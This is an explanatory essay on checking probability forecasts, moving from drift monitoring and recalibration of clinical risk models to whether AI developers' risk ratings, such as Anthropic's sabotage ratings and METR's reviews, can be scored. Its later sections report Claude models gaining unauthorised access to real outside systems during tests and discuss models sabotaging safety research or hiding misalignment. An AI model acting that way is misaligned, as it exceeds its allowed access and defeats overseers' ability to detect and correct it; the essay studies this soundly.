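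At a Latin American heart centre 2,600 metres above sea level, the same formula's estimates were too low rather than too high. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports 117 deaths among 1,486 patients, 2.5 times the expected number. The estimates were too low in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend. A EuroSCORE 3 has recently appeared, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, but no single adjustment to the overall level of predicted risk could suit both the Netherlands and this centre.

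The kidney-injury studies come closer to separating the causes. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models built from the same admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested on each of the next nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination, with AUCs of around 0.75, but increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the growing overestimate closely followed that fall. If nothing else had changed, subtracting 0.23 from the log-odds of every estimate would have corrected them, turning 20% into 16.5%.

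The links between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed. As they did, the regressions got steadily worse, while the errors of the neural network and the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) stayed small. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared these results with those of models predicting death within 30 days of admission. There, the changing mix of patients caused the drift, and the more flexible methods were again less affected. This may be because a flexible model captures more of the differences between kinds of patient, so a new mix exposes fewer hidden errors.

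### Watching the forecasts

The quickest check looks only at the forecasts. Banks use the population stability index to see whether the people they score today resemble those they scored when they built the model. If $p_j$ is the old share of cases in group $j$ and $q_j$ the new share, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (q_j-p_j)\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

Take the hospital that gave 50% of its patients an estimate of 10%, 30% of them an estimate of 30%, and 20% of them an estimate of 70%. If the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is

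$$(-0.1)\ln 0.8+0+(0.1)\ln 1.5\approx 0.022+0.041=0.063.$$

Banks usually treat anything below 0.1 as stable.

The index can be calculated immediately because it doesn't use outcomes, but this also means it doesn't show whether a change is harmful. In the warning sign example, it is 0.20 when more patients have the sign, which is a harmless change, and zero in both cases where the estimates went wrong. A high value is a good reason to look more closely at the outcomes, but a low value doesn't show that the estimates are still right.

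### Counting outcomes as they arrive

Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. A hospital can't use the factory version because a surgeon who takes on very sick patients will have more deaths. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted the chart to patients whose risks differ.

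The chart compares two hypotheses about each patient: that the stated risk $p$ is right, and that the true odds are $R$ times as high. Under the second hypothesis the risk is $Rp/(1-p+Rp)$. Each outcome adds the logarithm of how much better the second hypothesis explains it:

$$W=\ln\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ if the patient dies},\qquad W=-\ln(1-p+Rp)\ \text{ if not}.$$

If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a stated risk of 2% adds $\ln(2/1.02)=0.673$ to the running total, and survival subtracts $\ln 1.02=0.020$. For a patient with a stated risk of 30%, death adds only 0.43 and survival subtracts 0.26. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later deterioration. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit.

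A higher limit makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real changes. Suppose every patient has a stated risk of death of 2% and the limit is 3. By a rough calculation, if the odds of death doubled, the chart would raise an alarm after a little over 300 patients on average. By then, about 13 patients would have died, compared with the six implied by the estimates. If the estimates were right, the chart would still raise a false alarm about once every 4,000 patients.

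A chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death will not detect a fall. EuroSCORE's overestimates of risk would have kept the chart's total near zero for a decade. To detect a fall, a hospital needs a second chart with $R$ set at one half, on which each survival adds a little to the total and each death subtracts a lot.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

Ordinary significance tests are designed for a fixed number of cases, so repeated checks produce extra false alarms. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem by using e-values, a newer way to measure evidence against a hypothesis.

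An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose a forecaster says that each case has a 1% risk, and a critic thinks the risk is 5%. The critic starts with £1 and stakes all of it on every case. If the event happens, her money is multiplied by 0.05/0.01, or 5. If it doesn't, her money is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. When the forecaster is right, the average multiplier is

$$0.01\times5+0.99\times\frac{0.95}{0.99}=1,$$

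so on average she neither gains nor loses. Suppose she plans to stop when she reaches £20. Her average final sum still can't exceed £1, so her chance of ever reaching £20 can't exceed one in twenty. She can therefore reject the forecast at the 5% level whenever her money reaches £20, however often she has looked and whatever made her stop. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a cautious p-value.

She would reach £20 if two events occurred among the first seven cases, or three among the first 47. If the true risk is 5%, reaching £20 takes her roughly 70 to 80 cases.

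If the critic's choice of 5% is too far above the true risk, she may fail to reject a forecast that is wrong. With these multipliers, her money grows in the long run only if the true risk is above about 2.5%. If the true risk is 2%, twice what the forecaster said, a few lucky runs raise her average winnings, but her money will almost certainly dwindle in the long run and she will probably never reject the forecast. Arnold and colleagues instead estimate the alternative from the outcomes so far and update it as more arrive. In their simulations, these tests detected miscalibration about as well as existing tests that do not allow early stopping.

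Earlier successes also delay the detection of a later change. After 100 cases without an event, the critic has less than 2p left. If the risk then rose to 5%, she would need about 170 more cases to reach £20. A CUSUM would start from zero and signal the change much sooner. It suits someone who expects a change and can accept an occasional false alarm, while the e-value is better for checking whether a forecaster's whole record is credible.

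### When outcomes come late

These tests require known outcomes, so a hospital must wait at least a month to check an estimate of the risk of death within 30 days, and a decade to check a ten-year estimate.

A CUSUM can also give a false alarm when deaths are recorded sooner than survivals. Suppose a hospital starts a CUSUM for 30-day deaths and performs 20 operations a day, each with a 2% risk. If it enters each death when it happens and each survival after 30 days, the first month contains only deaths. The fifth death raises the total to 3.37 and sets off the alarm, although the hospital expects about 12 deaths from that month's 600 operations. Entering every patient's outcome on the thirtieth day prevents this, but deaths then appear on the chart up to a month later.

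Forecasts can also overlap. If someone forecasts every month what will happen over the next year, twelve forecasts are open at any time and a single event can settle several of them. The critic then has to place new bets before earlier ones are settled. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, gives a stricter limit for forecasts made $k$ steps ahead. To reject at level $\alpha$, the e-value must reach $2.718\ln(k)/\alpha$. For a year's forecasts made monthly, with $\alpha = 0.05$, this raises the limit from 20 to about 135.

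### Repairing the estimates

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its output, using a function fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of the original estimate, the simplest versions are

$$\ell'=\ell+a,\qquad \ell'=\ell/T,\qquad \ell'=a+b\,\ell.$$

Shifting the intercept adds the same amount $a$ to every log-odds, which is the right repair when only the base rate has changed. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a constant $T$, and a $T$ above 1 pulls all estimates towards 50%. Platt scaling does both, using the same line that Cox's regression uses to detect miscalibration to correct the estimates. Isotonic regression fits no line and replaces the estimates with the pooled frequencies that the CORP method uses for its diagrams.

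The hospital with 100 patients shows the drawback of the extra freedom. It estimated risks of 10%, 30% and 70%, and the observed frequencies were 8%, 40% and 60%, but these differences could easily have been due to chance. The last two columns give each method's remaining average squared error, depending on which figures are the true risks.

| Method | 10% becomes | 30% becomes | 70% becomes | Error if the original estimates are right | Error if the observed frequencies are right |
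|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.0052 |
| Intercept shift | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.0052 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.4% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.0002 | 0.0045 |
| Platt scaling | 11.3% | 30.1% | 66.6% | 0.0003 | 0.0044 |
| Isotonic regression | 8% | 40% | 60% | 0.0052 | 0 |

Isotonic regression fits the random variation in the sample as well as any real pattern. The two scaling methods can neither help nor harm much here, because no straight line fits these errors.

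Recalibration methods need more data when they have more quantities to estimate. An intercept shift requires only the ratio of actual to expected events. Chance typically moves that ratio by about 10% with 100 events and by about 32% with ten. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even checking a model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Platt scaling also requires a slope, which can be estimated only with events at both low and high estimates. If every patient with a complication in a small sample has a higher estimate than every patient without one, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the recalibrated estimates are all 0% or 100%. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* nevertheless recommends Platt scaling for small data sets, because it compares it with methods such as isotonic regression, which needs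 even more data.

Isotonic regression fails worst on rare harms. If none of the 500 patients with the lowest estimates has died, it assigns a risk of zero to the next patient whose estimate is that low. By the rule of three, that patient's risk could be as high as 0.6%, and if the patient died, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

One fault of temperature scaling is that it always leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged. Lowering EuroSCORE's average estimate from 7.6% to the actual rate of 2.8% would require a $T$ of about 0.70, which pushes estimates away from 50%. An estimate of 60% would then rise to 64%, although the formula overestimated the danger. An intercept shift of about −1.05 would work much better, and would lower an estimate of 20% to about 8%.

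A function of the estimate alone cannot repair a model that has begun to give the same estimate to patients with different risks. Suppose two patients both have an estimate of 20%, one because of age and the other because of a blood test that no longer predicts risk. Every method here will give them the same new estimate, so somebody has to refit the model.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did best among the strategies it tested on clinical data. But each update also fits some noise. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the calibration intercept of a model that was never updated drifted steadily away from zero when the event rate was changing. When the rate was constant, however, the updated models ended up further from perfect calibration than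 the one that was never updated.

Choosing how much past data to use raises the same problem. A short window follows changes quickly but contains few events, while a long one includes many patients from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on patients in hospital with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients. Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, uses the data to choose the window. Her system updates a calibration curve with every new outcome, raises an alarm when calibration gets worse, and suggests which recent patients to use for the correction. A further test then selects the simplest correction that performs about as well as the more complicated ones. This seems better than a fixed yearly update, which would come too late after a sudden change and be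 unnecessary in a year when little changed.

### Making pooled forecasts more extreme

Averages of several forecasts are often too cautious, because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Extremising corrects this by moving the pooled forecast away from 50%. A common version averages the log-odds of $n$ forecasts and multiplies the result by a number $d$ greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

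If $\bar p$ is the probability with the average log-odds, this is the same as

$$\hat p=\frac{\bar p^{\,d}}{\bar p^{\,d}+(1-\bar p)^d},$$

so extremising raises the odds to the power $d$. On the log-odds scale it is a plain stretch, and it equals temperature scaling with $T=1/d$, or Platt scaling without the shift.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out this connection in *AIA Forecaster*, their report on a forecasting system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a Platt correction with a slope of $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, moves the resulting probability away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge. When OpenAI's model o3 was asked whether a swimming record would stand for another month, it reached a probability of over 99% in its reasoning but lowered its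 answer to 97% to allow for surprises.

Their comparison on questions from ForecastBench also shows how a fitted correction can overfit. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to similar questions | Fitted to another set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised average of log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
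| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling lost about half its benefit when it was fitted to a different set of questions, and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its benefit. A slope taken from earlier research did almost as well as one fitted to the same kind of question. Superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) who answered these questions would also have gained from stretching their estimates, and the best factor for them was 1.72.

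These results are Brier scores, so they provide very little evidence about small risks. Multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt3$ turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%, but it turns 1% into 0.035% and 0.1% into about 1 in 157,000. If the 1% was right, changing it to 0.035% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by 43%.

The stretch can even go the wrong way. Suppose a failure has a base rate of 1%, and two engineers each find a different, independent sign that is ten times as likely before a failure. Each will say 9.2%. Together their evidence multiplies the odds by a hundred, which makes the risk about 50%. Doubling the log-odds of 9.2% gives 1%, as if they had found nothing. The stretch should start from the base rate, $\ell_0$:

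$$\hat\ell=\ell_0+d\,(\bar\ell-\ell_0).$$

With $d=2$, this gives the correct 50%. Extremising away from 50% makes sense only when the event would have had about an even chance without any special evidence.

### Teaching people to be less extreme

People can also learn to recalibrate themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They made 100 judgments with feedback on the right answer, then practised while seeing an AI system's prediction after each picture, and finally made 120 judgments alone.

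Every participant saw the same AI, which classified 94% of the cells correctly, but how confident it appeared varied by group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that accurate. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

Only the people who saw the original, badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and their calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so their estimates were still too extreme, but much less so. The miscalibration part of the other groups' scores stayed at about 0.065. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

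Probably only the AI was accurate enough to justify near-certain estimates. The novices were right about 70% of the time, but at the start almost half their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. An AI that was justifiably near-certain gave them no reason to make their estimates less extreme, but a cautious AI did. Making every estimate less extreme is enough to improve calibration, even if people learn nothing new about cells. Half the cells were cancerous, so moving estimates towards 50% also moved them towards the base rate. With a rare disease, the same habit would lead people to overestimate the risk.

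### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A gap between forecasts and outcomes can arise because the forecasts were wrong or because somebody acted on them. Van Calster and colleagues describe the second problem for medical models. If doctors treat the patients with high estimated risk and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment.

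Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of kidney injury for each of 100 patients, and the hospital treats everyone above 20% with a drug that halves the risk. Fifteen patients are injured instead of thirty. A CUSUM set to detect lower odds will signal drift, and an analyst may recalibrate the estimate to 15%. Similar patients then fall below the threshold and don't get the drug, so thirty in every hundred are injured. The model now seems to underestimate the risk, so the analyst raises the estimate again. The cycle repeats even though each correction fits the latest data.

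Doctors acting on the estimates can't have caused the fall in kidney injuries among the American veterans, because the researchers built and tested those models on old records and no doctor had seen the estimates. This explanation is harder to rule out for a formula in daily use, such as EuroSCORE.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If a bank estimates that a company has a high risk of default and other lenders therefore refuse to renew its loans, the company may default as a result, and the estimate will look accurate. Computer scientists call forecasts "performative" when they make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

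Checking a warning requires a record of what people did in response. If patients have an estimated 30% risk of injury without treatment, and a trial has shown that a drug halves that risk, then 15 injuries among 100 treated patients match the estimate. This check is only as reliable as the assumption that the trial's result applies to these patients. If a hospital doesn't yet know whether the drug works, it can give it to a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare the 30% estimate with the injury rate in the other half. Once it knows that the drug prevents serious harm, it can no longer ethically withhold it, so it has to estimate the untreated risk from older data or an assumed treatment effect.

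## What risk estimates do AI developers publish, and can they be checked?

Checking a forecast requires a stated probability, a defined event and a deadline, and AI developers rarely publish all of these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk ratings in words such as "very low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify their models by capability. Most percentages come from company leaders giving their own opinions in interviews.

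### Anthropic's ratings

Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model (one that acts in ways its developers did not intend) will help cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's reports used similar wording until August 2026.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
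|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

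Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic had already written in June that its assessment "remains that risk is low", in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

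Anthropic had mixed the terms "low" and "very low" before. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated three dangers "very low", two of them with the addition "but not negligible", and a fourth "low", then summed up all four as "low". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety arguments, also mixed the terms in its first review of these ratings. In the summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was "low", and in the main text that it was "very low". If "low" sometimes includes "very low", nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the estimate moved in August.

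The sentences stating these ratings contain no percentage or time period. Anthropic's February table does not define "very low" numerically, whereas the US nuclear regulator does give a numerical definition for "very low safety significance".

The period a rating covers is just as hard to determine. Anthropic (2025) published its first rating in late October but based it mainly on conditions in early summer, so it partly described the past. The company now plans a new report every three to six months, and a rating might cover only the time until the next one. But sabotage today could contribute to a catastrophe years later, so anyone scoring the rating would need to know how long to wait.

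In February, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It intended the term to have its plain meaning, and dealt separately with laws that set specific thresholds. Most people would agree that human extinction counts, but they might disagree about a cyberattack that shuts down banks in several countries for a month.

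### An event that is itself a change in risk

The February report defines sabotage as a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems "in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. The event that Anthropic rated is therefore an increase in the probability of a later catastrophe. The report gives one number for the size of this increase, in stating that Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

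Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe was 2% and sabotage raised it to 3%. In 97 cases out of 100, no catastrophe would follow, and the sabotage might never be discovered. If a catastrophe did follow, there would be a two-in-three chance that it would have happened without the sabotage. Neither outcome would show whether the rating was right, so somebody checking it would have to discover the sabotage and estimate how much it raised the risk.

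A rating also depends on which developers' systems it covers. According to Anthropic's February report, each assessment covers both the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These can be very different. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.6%. But the summary table gives one rating for each danger.

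Ratings are also hard to compare over time because what they rate has changed. The February report focused on Opus 4.6, while the August report covered two more capable models. Anthropic also broadened its description of the threat from "catastrophic outcomes" to "significantly harmful outcomes", which are more probable even if the danger has stayed the same. Its rating still refers to catastrophic harm, however.

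### What "low times low" can mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the reasoning behind the misalignment rating as eight claims. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment that might arise by accident. One is the kind it has already observed. Another is severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, which Anthropic calls pervasive. The last is severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which it calls context-dependent. For each kind, the risk is a product:

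$$\text{risk}=P(\text{misalignment})\times\text{harm if nothing stops it}\times P(\text{mitigation fails}).$$

The total is the sum of the three products, plus the risk from routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has not thought of and the risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Anthropic judges both risks to be low.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that mitigation fails |
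|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for likelihood and harm together | – | Low |

This structure is useful because it shows readers which step they disagree with, but multiplying the probabilities requires numbers. The product of two "low" probabilities can't be higher than either of them, but how much lower it is depends on what "low" means. If it means 10%, the product is 1%, and if it means 1%, the product is one in 10,000. A 1% chance of a global catastrophe would alarm most people.

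"Low harm" is harder still, because harm is not a probability and has no natural upper limit. A loss of $10 billion is low compared with the end of civilisation but high compared with most industrial accidents. Five terms that each just qualify as "low" could also add up to a total that doesn't.

Converting the words in Anthropic's argument to numbers shows how wide a range of probabilities they allow. Anthropic claims that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The American intelligence standard ICD 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. It doesn't define "somewhat likely", but using its range for "likely", 55% to 80%, would leave a 20% to 45% chance that mitigation fails. Multiplying the chances of misalignment and failed mitigation gives a 1% to 9% probability that a severely misaligned model would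 exist and that nobody would prevent the harm. Anthropic has not adopted that standard and probably has much smaller numbers in mind, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

Anthropic was right to estimate the chance of mitigation separately for each kind of misalignment. Safeguards could work worst on a model that is misaligned everywhere, in which case a success rate from milder cases would be too optimistic for that model.

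How strongly the evidence supports "very unlikely" depends partly on whether Anthropic's reasons are independent. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its current models have no unknown pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, the way it trained the current ones, and its tests of their behaviour. It says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that each reason alone would lower a probability of 50% to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Four independent reasons would together lower the odds to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. If all four came from the same evidence, the probability would stay at 20%.

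They do overlap. Much of the argument assumes that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it, because models are unlikely to be able to hide such behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and that if it is false, the four reasons tell us nothing and the probability goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then

$$0.9\times0.004+0.1\times0.5\approx5\%.$$

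Almost all of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong, as with the safety arguments for particle colliders. Better evidence of the same four kinds would barely lower it. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the change in its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" "reflects our increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It does not cite a new route to catastrophe as a reason.

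Greater uncertainty alone can be a good reason to raise an estimate of a very small probability. Suppose someone's best guess is 1 in 10,000, and she is 95% sure the true risk is within a factor of ten of that in either direction. If her uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), the average of the risks she considers possible is about 2 in 10,000. If she becomes less sure and widens the range to a factor of a hundred, the average rises to about 16 in 10,000, because the larger values she can no longer rule out raise it more than the smaller ones lower it. She should use this average in a decision, so her probability is now about eight times as high, even though her best guess is the same.

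Whether the August change makes sense therefore depends on what the rating measures. If "low" describes an average over everything Anthropic considers possible, which is what someone planning for a disaster would want, the rating should rise with uncertainty. But uncertainty alone is no reason to change a rating that describes the company's best guess.

Anthropic could also have reduced some of the uncertainty itself. When it published the August report, it had not yet examined the records of a separate incident in which Mythos 5 behaved in unauthorised ways during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. It was still planning to do so in September.

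### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments at least four times. For the 2025 report, it saw unredacted drafts and non-public evidence, and interviewed employees. It agreed that each of nine routes to catastrophe contributed little expected risk. Anthropic also made three general claims. METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, and "mostly" agreed that the model could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that the model could engage in simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

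METR also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. METR's review had some effect. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the overall risk rating, this time for Opus 4.6, but asked for more analysis in places. METR also treated the absence of a major incident in the model's first weeks of public use as evidence for the conclusion.

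We learn even less about the risk of a catastrophe from a few quiet weeks than we learn about a dam from ten years without a failure. A month without a catastrophe favours a risk of 0.01% a year over a risk of 1% a year by a factor of only 1.0008. A quiet month is more informative about smaller, more frequent incidents. If a reckless model would cause one visible incident a month on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none, so a month without one favours the view that the model is harmless by a factor of 2.7. A quiet month is therefore useful evidence about carelessness, but almost no evidence about catastrophe and even less about sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide.

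In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January, before METR wrote its review. This happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement about the public record could still have been correct. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless people have searched for them thoroughly.

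In May, METR disagreed with Anthropic for the first time about whether a report supported its conclusion. Anthropic's February report had rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development, in which AI models speed up technical progress, as "very low". In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers write that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The risk could still be very low even if the report doesn't adequately support that rating.

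The review of the August rating was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say their work was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

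Agreement from a reviewer is worth less than a second estimate made from separate evidence. METR worked largely from information that Anthropic supplied, so anything missing from that information would have misled both. Two people who agree on "very low" may also have different probabilities in mind, as Sherman Kent's analysts did when they agreed on "a serious possibility".

### Levels of capability

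The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

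These levels are easier to check than a risk rating, and checking them doesn't require waiting for a disaster. If OpenAI places a model below "High" for cyberattacks and an outside tester then shows that the model can do what the definition of "High" describes, the classification was wrong.

A capability level alone doesn't determine the probability of harm. At the same capability level, a model poses a very different risk if ten vetted researchers use it than if anyone can download it. To convert a level into a probability, one would need to know how many people would try to cause harm, how often the model would help them succeed, and how often safeguards would stop them. A model could therefore have "High" capability in OpenAI's framework and "low" risk in the terms of Anthropic's reports without contradiction.

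Anthropic uses capability thresholds as well as ratings. Between February and August, it changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. After such a change, a model can move to a different class even if its capabilities haven't changed.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in 2025, comes closer to asking for a forecast. Companies that sign its chapter on safety agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the Code's term for risks on the largest scale. They may give the estimate as a number or as a qualitative score such as "moderate", so a company can comply without publishing a probability that readers could check with the Brier score or a reliability diagram.

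Defining the event is a problem here too. The code and the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that many governments support, both cover the risk that humans lose control of AI. Their definitions differ in which outcomes count and how soon those outcomes are expected. Two forecasters using different definitions could give different probabilities and both be right.

### The chief executive's 25%

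Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" with AI. In an interview two years earlier, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That estimate combined problems with the models themselves, misuse by people or governments, conflict between countries, and other ways society might fail to cope.

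Neither statement was about human extinction alone, so an article that quotes 25% as Amodei's estimate of extinction misstates which event he was estimating. "Really, really badly" is also too vague to score. If AI caused a long war that killed two million people, he could reasonably say that he had meant this kind of outcome, or that he hadn't.

Anthropic's chief executive could believe both that there is a 25% chance of disaster and that his company's risk is "very low", as it claims. His figure covers all AI developers, many kinds of harm and no stated period, while the company's rating covers only misalignment in its current models. If the 25% applied to the next 20 years at a constant hazard, it would amount to about 1.4% a year, or 0.5% over the roughly four months between two risk reports. Only part of that 0.5% would come from misalignment, and less still from misalignment in Anthropic's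 models. The risk would also be lower now than later if more capable models are more dangerous.

Unlike "very low", the personal figure can be compared, at least roughly, with other people's numbers. It is higher than the 20% median of the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussion, although that group was forecasting a narrower event.

### Four incidents and a rating

Incidents in 2026 gave outsiders something to compare with the ratings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without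 the cyber safeguards that released models have.

No catastrophe followed. One would expect that whether the risk was "very low", "low" or even "moderate", so it provides almost no evidence about which rating was correct.

One could treat the incidents as precursors, as the nuclear regulator treats a failed generator, but that requires the probability that each incident would have led to a catastrophe. Four incidents imply an expected 0.004 catastrophes if that probability was one in a thousand, and 0.000004 if it was one in a million. The regulator takes this probability from a model of the plant, but nobody has a comparable model of how a software break-in by an AI system leads to the collapse of a civilisation.

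Even the frequency of the incidents is hard to state. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in August, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, which gives a rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most transcripts in the second group gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The four incidents also aren't independent, since they came from one partner's tests and the same kind of mistake.

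The incidents do test some of the reasons behind the rating. Anthropic concluded that they showed two recurring problems. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic's system cards, which report its assessments of models' behaviour before release, had described milder forms of both problems. Anthropic considers the incidents more serious, so it had underestimated how severe these problems could get.

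People disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. According to a critic whom thezvi quotes, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim. A model that believes it is in a simulation may indeed have no harmful intention, but it could still cause a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic's own description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so the rating should account for recklessness whatever the models' goals were.

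The earliest known incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so it made its February, April and June ratings without knowing about it. Those ratings weren't necessarily wrong, but the delay shows that Anthropic's knowledge of its own models' behaviour could be seven months out of date, which is longer than the interval it plans between reports.

### A research rating and its premise

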